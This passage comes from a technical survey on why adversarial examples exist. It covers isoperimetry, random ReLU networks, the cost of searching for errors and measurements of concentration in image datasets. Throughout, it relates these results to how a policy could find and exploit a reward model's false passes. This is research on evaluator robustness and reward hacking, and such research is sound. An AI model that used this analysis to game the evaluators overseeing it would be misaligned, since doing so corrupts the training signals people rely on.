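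A reward model produces scores instead of classes, and Dai and Gifford leave such outputs to future work. A pass mark turns the scores into two classes, and the theorems then apply to the rarer one. If passes are rare, they guarantee that most passing outputs lie close to failing ones. But a policy searching for a high score has to find a passing output close to a failing one. The Gaussian inequality also covers this case, with a distance that depends on how rare passes are. If 1% of outputs pass, at least 37% of all outputs lie within 2L of a pass, and at least 99% lie within 4.7L. If one in a million passes, the guaranteed share within 2L falls to 0.3%, and the distance that covers 99% rises to 7.1L. For the cube, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues calculate that reaching a chosen region of volume V adds about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the distance, which is 1.2 for a region of 1% and 2.1 for one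 in a million.

Many of these nearby passes may be correct. Changing one digit can turn a wrong answer to a sum into a right one, which an evaluator should pass. To exploit an error, a policy needs a nearby output that the evaluator wrongly passes, so the relevant measure is that of the false passes. If an evaluator passes 10% of outputs and a tenth of those passes are wrong, its false passes have a measure of 1%, and the distances are again 2L for 37% of outputs and 4.7L for 99%. For a panel, the relevant measure is that of the outputs that every member wrongly passes. The theorem on shared perturbations does not give this measure, because two evaluators can agree on 95% of outputs and share either all of their errors or none.

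For language models, even these figures depend on a generator that can't be smooth in the simple sense, because text changes by whole tokens and a continuous movement of the latent vector must make the output jump. The theorem allows for jumps if one replaces 2L with the largest number of tokens that can change when the latent vector moves by 2. That number may be the length of the whole text if a step of that size can change the subject of an answer.

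## Proofs about particular networks and about the cost of finding errors

The theorems above cover every classifier, but only if the data are concentrated or come from a smooth generator. Other theorems apply to any input but make assumptions about the network. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that these address the more interesting cases. Tiny changes to photographs don't mislead people, so a robust way of classifying photographs exists. A proof that no classifier could be robust therefore can't explain why trained networks aren't robust on them.

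These theorems concern *ReLU networks*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer combines its inputs into one number, whose sign is the network's answer. The theorems apply to one fixed input and a network whose weights are all random, as they usually are at the start of training.

### Why one step changes a random network's answer

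The gradient of the output f at an input x lists how quickly f changes as each coordinate of x increases. Its length, ‖∇f(x)‖, is the rate of change in the steepest direction. If a ReLU network adds no constants to its sums, its output is the inner product of the gradient and the input:

f(x) = ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. With random weights, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. Like a coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere, cos θ is therefore typically about 1/√d, so the output is far smaller than the product of the two lengths. As long as the gradient stays the same, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. That length is about ‖x‖/√d, which is 3.6% of the input's length for 784 dimensions and 0.26% for 150,528.

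The gradient does change a little, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that the change is negligible for networks with one hidden layer. The paper scales the input to length √d, so that each neuron's sum is typically about 1. A step of length 1 in a random direction changes each sum by only about 1/√d, so only neurons whose sum was already close to zero switch. With 784 dimensions, about 1% of neurons do. The gradient depends on the weights, so a gradient step isn't in a random direction, and the proof has to bound the change for all short steps at once.

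Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples. They also note that with ReLU neurons, the same direction works for every input.

Daniely and Schacham's proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removes this condition for networks of any fixed depth. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to each small patch of the input.

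| Theorem | Depth | Width | How a search finds the sign change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed | shrinks sharply at each layer | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues (ReLU case) | two layers | above about d·log²d, below about exp(d^0.24) | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed | no exponential gap between layers | one gradient step |
| Daniely (ReLU case) | fixed | channels must outnumber the logarithm of the input's size | no method given |

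The conditions on width involve very large constants. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ·log w)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, w is the greatest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even if C is 1, a network with one hidden layer would need layers of roughly 10⁷⁸⁰ units. The theorem therefore describes the limit of very wide networks, and the evidence for networks of realistic size comes from experiments.

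Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a suitably wide random network with at least d³ layers has nearly the same output for every input of a given length, so there is no sign change to find. This happens because each layer reduces the angle between inputs. In a very wide network, two inputs at right angles are 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and about 5° after a hundred. For inputs with 784 dimensions, d³ is about 480 million, and nobody has established how sensitivity declines between a few layers and that depth.

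Daniely's proof returns to isoperimetry but applies it to the weights. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and the rotated weights are as likely as the original ones. One can therefore study a single network's outputs on randomly rotated copies of the input instead of random networks' outputs on the input itself. The argument is simplest if negating the input negates the output, as it does for some activation functions other than ReLU. The output is then positive for half of the rotated copies and negative for the other half, and by the isoperimetric inequality for rotations, most copies are close to one whose output has the opposite sign.

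The dimension in this theorem is the number of values at each position. A colour image has three, which is too few for a useful guarantee. Language models represent each token as a vector, often with thousands of numbers. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the version without ReLU guarantees that 90% of random networks have a sign change within 15% of the input's length. But none of the four theorems covers attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

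A reward model also has a single output, but only differences between its scores matter, so the near-linearity is more relevant than the sign. In the two-layer ReLU network, the output's typical size and the gradient's length are both about 0.71, so a step of length t can raise the score by about t times its typical size, provided t is much smaller than √d. For 784 dimensions, changing the input by 10% of its length can raise the score by about 2.8 times its typical size. However, a random network's scores don't measure quality, so this is a change in prediction, not an error. For text, the step would also turn token vectors into vectors that correspond to no token.

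### What training leaves in place

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d is 1. For most images, gradient descent found a point within a distance of a few units where the network's output had the opposite sign.

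Part of a trained network can remain random. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the weights on that pixel never change, and brightening it alters the output by an amount that depends on the random starting weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study this effect for data in any flat subspace. If ℓ of the d dimensions are at right angles to the data, and k of the m hidden neurons are active, the gradient in those ℓ dimensions almost always has length at least

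√(kℓ / 2md).

For data in a 32-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, with half of the neurons active, this is 0.49. Training doesn't compensate by making the outputs very large, because the usual loss has almost no gradient once an output is confidently correct. So for the training inputs with the smallest outputs, the distance to a sign change grows only as a power of log d, while the input's length grows as √d.

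A large gradient doesn't guarantee a sign change, and the theorem that does guarantee one requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). In the 784-dimensional example, this condition allows at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call it a technical limitation of their proof. They also train only the first layer.

This weakness is avoidable. Starting with much smaller weights shrinks the leftover part directly. Regularization, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, shrinks it gradually. If each step removes one part in 10,000, about 37,000 steps reduce it 40-fold. In 784 dimensions, that is enough to make the required change comparable to the input's length. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using points from a sphere and handwritten digits. The distance to the boundary increased for unrestricted attacks and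 for attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace, but hardly changed for attacks within it.

The same mechanism could affect an evaluator of text. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up the weights of its tokens. A token that appears in none of the compared answers keeps its starting weight. If that weight is high, a policy can raise its score by repeating the token. Actual reward models usually start from a trained language model, so their starting weights aren't random and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

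Training can also produce a fragile network when a robust one exists. Take m training inputs of length √d, all at right angles to one another and each labelled +1 or −1. A robust network can have one neuron per training input, active only when the inner product of that training input and the current input exceeds d/2. Moving a training input by less than half its length leaves its own neuron on and the others off, so the answer can't change.

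*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient training doesn't lead to such a network. When the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, small perturbations of them change the answers of every two-layer ReLU network to which training could converge. Each neuron's weights in these networks are a combination of training inputs. The perturbation follows the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A step in this direction raises the weighted sum of every neuron that counts towards +1 and lowers that of every neuron that counts towards −1, and a step in the opposite direction does the reverse.

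A linear classifier that uses this direction as its weights shows how the effect accumulates. The distance from each training input to the classifier's boundary is 1/√m of the input's length. With 100 training inputs, that distance is 10% of the input's length, compared with 50% for the robust network.

The result assumes that training continues indefinitely, and it covers only the training inputs themselves. It also limits their number, because one step in the proof is useful only if the number of inputs times the largest inner product between two different inputs is below d. For random inputs in 784 dimensions, that means fewer than 28. Melamed and colleagues need no such limit, and their perturbations also work on new inputs from the subspace.

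### The number of parameters that smoothness requires

A network can also be fragile because it is too small. According to Melamed and colleagues, Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a network with few parameters can't both fit its training data and have a small Lipschitz constant L. Here L applies to the network's output rather than to a generator's images.

A counting argument starts with n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, half of them labeled +1 and half −1 at random. A function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on the sphere, by concentration of measure. For any such function fixed in advance, the probability that its output is at least 1 on all the positive points and at most −1 on all the negative ones is at most about exp(−nd/2L²).

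Suppose n is 60,000, d is 784 and L is 2. With this value of L, no change shorter than half the input's length can flip a fitted label. The probability is then about exp(−5.9 million). A network with p 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2¹⁶ᵖ functions, so p must be at least about 530,000 for any of them to have a realistic chance of fitting. Without the smoothness requirement, fitting the labels takes about 60,000 bits, or 3,750 parameters. Requiring smoothness therefore multiplies the number of parameters needed by about 140, and this factor grows in proportion to d.

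Having enough parameters doesn't make a network smooth, since training may still produce a steep function. A large L doesn't mean that errors lie near most inputs, because the function may be steep in only a few places. The argument also assumes that the network fits every label, including random ones, so it doesn't apply to a reward model that doesn't memorize the inconsistent judgements in its training data.

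### Finding an error that exists

How hard it is to find a nearby error depends on what the search can observe. For example, an input might consist of 10,000 switches. One setting of each switch earns a point, but the searcher doesn't know which setting. The evaluator passes every input with at least 5,000 points. The searcher starts from an input with 4,950 points, so flipping 50 of the switches that aren't earning points is enough to pass.

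| What the search observes | Tries needed | Switches changed |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient of the points total | 1 | 50 |
| The points total of each input | about 100 | 50 |
| Pass or fail, with 50 random changes per try | about 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Pass or fail, with 1,000 random changes per try | about 10 | 1,000 |

With access to the total, the search can flip one switch at a time and keep each change that helps, which is about half of them. With only pass/fail verdicts on nearby inputs, it can't tell which changes help, because every input it tries fails until one passes. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) prove a general version of this in *Computational Concentration of Measure*. If a search sees only pass/fail verdicts and tests only inputs close to the original, no polynomial number of tries is enough in the worst case, even when half of all inputs pass.

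The random ReLU networks behave similarly. One gradient computation gives the direction of the step. Without gradients, a search can estimate the direction by changing each of the d coordinates in turn, which takes d + 1 scores. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score by only 1/√d as much. Someone who has a reward model's weights can compute gradients with respect to the token vectors, but a policy in training usually receives only scores.

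Etesami and colleagues also give an algorithm that succeeds with pass/fail verdicts alone, by testing inputs far from the original. It applies to inputs whose n coordinates are independent, such as sequences of independent tokens, and to any target set of measure ε. The algorithm goes through the positions in order. At each one, it estimates the chance of landing in the target set if it redraws all later positions at random. It then applies three rules, where λ is a small number:

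- if some token would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, it inserts the best token;
- if the existing token would divide the chance by at least e^λ, it also inserts the best token;
- otherwise it keeps the existing token.

The bound on the number of changes comes from the logarithm of the chance of landing in the target set, which has to rise from ln ε to 0. Each change raises it by at least λ, and each unchanged position lowers it by at most λ²/2 on average. With the best choice of λ, the average number of changes is at most √(2n·ln(1/ε)). For 1,000 tokens and a target set of measure 1%, this is 96, which is also what Talagrand's bound gave for 99% of inputs. Here λ is 0.096, so the algorithm changes a token when that raises the chance by at least about 10%.

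This calculation assumes the algorithm has the exact chances. In practice it must estimate them, and it aborts if the chance becomes too small to measure. The running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε but can still be long. Estimating a 1% chance to within about 5% of its value takes some 40,000 random completions, and the algorithm needs such an estimate for each token it considers.

Using the algorithm to target an evaluator's errors would require knowing which verdicts are wrong. Searching for high scores doesn't require this, because the target set can be all outputs that score above a chosen threshold. Etesami and colleagues note that their method works for any such range of values. As with the nearby passes above, some of the outputs this search finds may deserve their scores.

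They also prove a version without the independence assumption, which suits text better. A random process generates n items in order, each depending on the earlier ones, and the algorithm may override some of them as they appear. The number of overrides needed is still proportional to √n for fixed ε and a fixed chance of success, but each override can change everything that follows. In the earlier example of an evaluator that misjudges only French documents, replacing the first word with a French one may be enough, though the finished document will have little in common with the English one it replaces. Steering a process into an error region with few overrides therefore doesn't require independence. Independence matters for finding an error close to a given text, which a policy that writes its own answers doesn't need to do.

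Some errors are close to every input but practically impossible to find. Suppose an evaluator gives full marks to any text that ends with a secret password of 20 random tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Every text is at most 20 changes from an error, but a random guess succeeds with probability about 10⁻⁹⁴. Scores don't help, because a partly correct password doesn't raise them. If the evaluator stores only a cryptographic hash of the password, a scrambled form from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, even reading the evaluator's weights doesn't help. This example is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee, because the algorithm's running time grows with 1/ε.

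In 2020, Sanjam Garg and colleagues constructed classifiers whose errors are computationally hard to find. Such constructions show that proving errors exist doesn't guarantee that a search will find them, but they don't show that ordinary training makes errors this hard to find. In the random networks, where the errors come from near-linearity, one gradient step is enough to find them.

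## Measurements of whether real data meet the assumptions

The theorems about error regions assume that the data are concentrated, and researchers have tested this assumption on samples of real images.

These measurements estimate h, the smallest measure that a set of measure at least α can have after it is expanded by a distance ε. If a classifier has an error rate of α, at least a share h of inputs lie within ε of an error. Its *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs with no error within ε, is therefore at most 1 − h. On the 500-dimensional sphere, an error rate of 1% and a distance of 0.21 give an h of 99%, so robust accuracy can't exceed 1%.

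Researchers cannot check every possible set, so they search for one that expands slowly. Apart from sampling error, h is at most the measure of the expansion of any set they find. A slowly expanding set can therefore show that the data are not concentrated, but failing to find one proves little because one may still exist.

### Searches for a slowly expanding error region

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for error regions in two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For the maximum distance, they looked for regions away from the crowded parts of the data. Their algorithm ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, groups the most crowded ones into clusters and encloses each cluster in a box. The error region is everything outside the boxes,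 and they measured its expansion on separate test images. For the Euclidean distance, they built the region from balls.

They then compared these regions with classifiers designed to be robust.

| Images and permitted change | Classifier | Errors without attack | Errors under attack | Lowest estimate for a similar error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum 0.3 | Madry and colleagues | 1.2% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
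| MNIST, Euclidean 1.5 | Schott and colleagues | 1.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 12.7% | 53.0% | 29.2% |

For CIFAR-10, the estimated limit on robust accuracy was 71%, while the trained network achieved 47%. Concentration could not explain the 24-point gap. In the first row, however, the network seemed to have almost reached the limit.

That impression came from the boxes. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans replaced them with half-spaces, which have a simple formula for the distance to any image. Their algorithm finds the directions in which the images vary most and tries a cut across each. It also tries variants of those directions that give the largest weights more influence. They tested both methods on artificial data with 784 independent normal coordinates,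 for which they could calculate the right answer. When each coordinate may move by one standard deviation, a region containing 5% of the data must grow to contain at least 26.0%. The half-space method found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the best region made from boxes grew to 89.8%.

The half-spaces also did better on every image collection.

| Data and maximum change | Size of region sought | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
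|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, the estimated limit on robust accuracy rose from 82% to almost 94%. A classifier with a 5% error rate cannot exceed 95% even without perturbations. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets.

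A simple example shows why such regions exist under the maximum distance. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly the images in which one chosen colour value is among the lowest 5%, and that this value varies roughly normally with a standard deviation of 0.25. A change of 8/255 is an eighth of a standard deviation, so only 6.4% of images are within reach of an error. For independent normal coordinates, Prescott and colleagues prove that no error region of the same probability puts fewer images within reach than one defined by a single coordinate.

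Under the Euclidean distance, the slow expansion comes from correlated pixels, which make photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. An error region can grow slowly if its boundary is a threshold along a high-variance direction, such as brightness. Suppose the average brightness of CIFAR-10 images has a standard deviation of 0.12, and the errors are the darkest 5%. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.12 is a Euclidean distance of 6.7, so a distance of 0.49 covers only 0.07 standard deviations and expands the error region from 5% to 5.8% of images. The search by Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 5.1% to 5.8% at this distance. If the values were independent and uniform, the isoperimetric inequality for the cube would make every region of 5% grow to at least 34%.

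### The errors that trained classifiers make

No ordinary training method would produce a classifier that errs only on dark images. The searches show that a robust error region exists, and anyone who has the correct labels can define a classifier that errs only there. They do not show whether a learning algorithm could find a classifier with comparable robustness.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, make this objection using two overlapping normal clusters, one for each class. The error region that expands least is a half-space at the far side of one cluster, where classification is easiest. Real classifiers make most of their errors between the clusters, where the classes are hard to tell apart.

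To restrict the search to plausible errors, they used CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that several people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's *label uncertainty* is 1, minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 90% choose "cat", the official label, and 8% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.18. A value near 2 suggests that the official label is wrong. More than 80% of the images are below 0.1. (The paper puts about 2% of images above 0.7 but also about 400 above 1.2, which can't both be right.)

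Average label uncertainty was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust classifiers misclassified. Zhang and Evans therefore looked for the slowest-expanding region with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. At a perturbation size of 8/255 and an error rate of 8%, they estimated a limit on robust accuracy of about 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels.

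At the time, the best model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had 66% robust accuracy and about 92% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). Concentration accounts for about 2 of the 26 points between them when labels are ignored and about 10 when they are included, which still leaves 16 unexplained. The 82% estimate may also be too low, because it comes from a heuristic search that used half of the 10,000 images to choose the region. It applies only to classifiers whose errors are at least that ambiguous.

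Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may be a more fundamental cause of vulnerability than concentration, but their own test of abstention makes it hard to attribute most of the vulnerability to them. When they let a classifier by Carmon and colleagues skip the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. This was close to 60.7%, the most that skipping 2% of images could achieve, but the classifier was still vulnerable on about two-fifths of the rest.

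These three models also give a rough idea of progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 47% for Madry and colleagues' network (2018) to 59.5% for Carmon and colleagues' (2019) and 66% for the 2021 leader. Clean accuracy rose from 87% to about 92%, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy shrank from 40 points to 26. Better training can narrow this gap further without changing the data, since each estimated limit was well above what the classifiers achieved.

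### Enlarging an image without adding information

In the sphere and cube theorems, the distance from a typical input to the nearest error shrinks, relative to the size of the space, as the dimension rises. This suggests that high-resolution photographs might be harder to protect than small ones. Shafahi and colleagues tested this inference by replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the image has 3,136 values instead of 784 but contains the same information.

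The paper proves that enlarging the images by a factor of b on each side doesn't meaningfully change the fundamental limit. If every classifier on the original images has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε for a share p of a class, then every classifier on the enlarged images has one within bε for the same share, and vice versa. The distance grows by a factor of b only because the enlarged images have b² times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel stays the same.

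The argument relies on converting each kind of classifier into the other. A classifier for enlarged images can label a small image by enlarging it first, which makes any adversarial change to the small image b times as long. Likewise, a classifier for small images can label a large one by averaging each block. Averaging divides the length of any change by at least b, so an attacker gains nothing by changing pixels in the same block by different amounts.

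Ordinary training doesn't produce these equally robust classifiers. The networks for enlarged digits were much easier to fool when trained without adversarial examples. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool them doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels per side, and doubled again from 56 to 112. The theorem predicts that the limit on this distance grows at the same rate. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks operate near that limit.

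They also compared digits at 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same dimension. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to a lower fundamental limit on robustness for more varied images, but they did not measure the density on which that limit depends. The later half-space estimates weaken this explanation, at least under the maximum distance, because they put the limit for CIFAR-10 far above the robustness of trained classifiers.

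### Localized classes and separated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier does exist. Their answer uses *localization*. A distribution is localized if it puts most of its probability in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. (They call this "concentrated", almost the opposite of what the word means in "concentration of measure".)

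Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier has an error rate of at most δ when an attacker can move each input by ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ in a set of volume at most

C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, a similar statement holds for all of them.

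The proof relies on how quickly a high-dimensional region loses volume as it shrinks. The safe members of a class are those that lie more than ε inside the region the classifier assigns to that class. Moving the boundary of a unit ball in 3,072 dimensions inwards by 1% of its radius leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a standard result on the volumes of combined sets, implies that a region of any other shape within the ball loses at least as large a share when its boundary moves inwards by the same distance. For almost the whole class to be safe, almost all of it must fit into the volume that remains.

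Localization is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes might occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require separation: each class k must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set Sₖ, and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack. It assigns label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, though overlaps between these regions need separate handling. The distance is 2ε because an attacker can move an input by ε, and the region labelled as another class extends ε beyond that class's set.

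Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere depends on the highest density of a class, as their cube bound does, so it guarantees nothing when that density is infinite. For example, suppose one class on a high-dimensional sphere lies within 0.1 of the north pole, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The polar class has infinite density at the pole, but a flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the two classes perfectly. If an attacker can move points by 0.01, only the tenth of the polar class nearest the cut is vulnerable, and almost none of the other class is, since nearly all of it lies near the equator. The cube bound fails in the same way for any class in an exponentially small volume.

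The theorem about error regions can still apply to localized data, however. The two spheres from the earlier experiments have zero volume, so both classes are as localized as possible, and they are 0.3 apart. A robust classifier exists, as the separation condition implies. But in 500 dimensions, any classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere has errors about 0.10 from a typical point. The theorem depends on how fast sets expand within the data, which can't be inferred from a small volume. The searches with boxes and half-spaces measure this expansion directly.

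### The same pictures at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured both localization and vulnerability as resolution changed. Instead of repeating pixels, they shrank large pictures, so the higher resolutions contain real additional detail. They used three collections:

- VegSeed, 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed;
- Food-30, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes;
- ResynthDB, 17,411 artificial images, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

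The volume of a class is estimated as that of the smallest box that contains its images and is aligned with the directions in which they vary most. The measure λ is the negative logarithm of this volume, divided by the dimension, so the box's sides have a typical length of exp(−λ) when the full range of a pixel value is 1. The table gives the average λ over classes.

| Pixels per side | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
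|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 48 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| 96 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box fell from 45% of the range to 5%, and the classes became more localized with every increase in resolution. At these side lengths, the cube bound is informative only when the typical change per value is at least about half the full range, which would ruin any picture.

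Some of the increase may come from the method. At 96 pixels, the box has 27,648 dimensions and needs more than 27,648 images to have any volume, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed the originals until each class had at least 30,000. That is still barely more than one image per dimension, which makes the box's shortest sides too short. For normally distributed data, this effect would raise λ by roughly 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels, compared with observed increases of 1.4 to 2.1. Using altered copies of the same images could make the effect larger.

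All the classes also share much of the localization. At 96 pixels, λ for VegSeed as a whole is 2.31, so the typical side of a class's box is still 55% as long as that of the whole collection's box. For ResynthDB, the figure is 79%. These boxes don't show whether the classes are separated, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that question generally intractable for real images.

They trained 192 networks to measure vulnerability. For each collection, they used four designs at four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels per side. The designs were MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images with captions. Each design had four versions: standard training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and noise removal from the input. They then followed the gradient from each correctly classified image to find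 the smallest change that made the network err. For the most robust network at each resolution, the next table gives the change that was enough to cause errors on 90% of images. The table converts the original mean squared changes into typical changes per value, in steps of 1/255.

| Pixels per side | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
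| 256 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

Adversarial examples became easier to construct in all three collections, even though the assumptions of the density bounds failed by a wider margin. On ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the typical change is smaller than half the step between 8-bit pixel values, so saving the image at that precision would erase much of it.

"Easier" here refers to the change per value. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the Euclidean distance to an adversarial example grew from 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 for Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.2 for ResynthDB. The distance to the fundamental limit would have grown 6.25-fold if the pictures had only been enlarged, as in the MNIST theorem, and would have stayed about the same if the data had been concentrated like the uniform cube. The measured distances grew by factors of 1.3 to 2.6, which lie between these two cases.

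Forcing a network to give one particular wrong answer took a change 1.5 to 2 times as large, in Euclidean distance, as forcing any wrong answer, averaged over the target classes. For the hardest class, the change was up to 2.5 times as large. The extra distance shrank as resolution increased for VegSeed and Food-30, but not consistently for ResynthDB. This matters for evaluators because a policy needs a high score from the evaluator, not just a different one.

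The adversarial training may have weakened as resolution rose. It used at most 200 gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had that Euclidean length, as is usual for this attack, the training examples were at most 2 away from the originals. On the 0–255 scale, that limits the typical change per pixel value to 4.6 at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. However, the decline also occurred without adversarial training. For MobileNet with standard training on Food-30, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 28.

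Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the structure of real data or the networks. The results on enlarged MNIST rule out dimension alone as the cause, and the half-space estimates make concentration unlikely to be the main cause for small photographs. No one has repeated those estimates on these larger pictures, so concentration could still contribute there. The networks are the most likely remaining source, because training can leave a network sensitive in directions along which the data hardly vary, and higher resolution adds many such directions.

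### Human judges and text

Pal and colleagues treat human vision as evidence that robust classification of photographs is possible. They describe people as very good but imperfect at resisting small Euclidean changes, and cite earlier work only for the imperfection. If they are right, their theorem implies that photographs are localized, which fits the box measurements. CIFAR-10H provides direct data on people, but only for unaltered images, so it shows which ordinary pictures people disagree about but not how they judge pictures optimized to mislead them. A person may resist an imperceptible change and still be a poor judge of outputs selected for their effect on people.

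These measurements all concern images, so none tests whether text is concentrated. A similar search could be run on a language model's answers, because a policy can generate as many samples as needed, but it would require a distance that reflects meaning better than the number of changed tokens does.

Some properties of text, such as length, also vary as widely as brightness does in photographs. Suppose a reward model overrates exactly the longest 1% of answers, and lengths are roughly normal with a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 300. Adding up to 96 tokens to each answer would put only 2.2% of answers in the error region. But for 1,000 independent tokens, 96 changes were enough to reach any error region of that size from 99% of inputs.

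## From perturbing an input to searching with a policy

If a reward model overrates the longest 1% of answers, its errors are far from most ordinary answers. A policy can still exploit them, because it can write a long answer directly instead of starting from an ordinary one and editing it. The inevitability theorems concern the neighbourhood of a given input, while a policy receives only a prompt and may produce any output.

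| | Perturbing an input | Searching with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One given input | A prompt, with a free choice of output |
| Limit on the search | Distance from the given input | KL divergence from the reference policy, or number of draws |
| What counts as success | Any error, or any change of answer | A high score that the output doesn't deserve |
| What the evaluator returns | Usually a label | Usually a score |
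| Input space | Usually continuous, as with pixels | Sequences of tokens |
| What a proof has to assume | Concentrated data, a smooth generator or a particular kind of network | Overrated outputs have nonzero probability and outscore the good ones |

The most important difference between perturbing an input and searching with a policy is what counts as success. Suppose a reward model adds a point to any answer that ends with a polite sentence. Adding that sentence to a correct proof raises the score, but the proof is still correct, so a policy that learns to add it does no harm. Harm requires a bad answer with a high score, which can happen either because a small change makes a bad answer pass or because the reward model overrates the answer without any change.

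The theorems about error regions apply to bad answers. If 99% of outputs lie within some distance of a false pass and 30% of outputs are bad, then at least about 97% of the bad ones lie within that distance. But a policy can write the false pass directly, so the distance doesn't matter. The problem then depends on how often the reference policy produces false passes and how highly the evaluator ranks them.

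Whether the evaluator returns labels or scores matters because scores let a search rank the passing outputs. The evaluator described earlier passes 10% of outputs, a tenth of them wrongly. If it reports only pass or fail, best-of-n can only pick a passing output at random, so 10% of its choices are wrong however large n becomes. If it also scores the passing outputs, the error rate of a long search depends on where the false passes rank. A long enough search returns almost nothing but false passes if they make up the entire top 1% of outputs, but avoids them if they all score below the correct passes.

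### The price of a rare output

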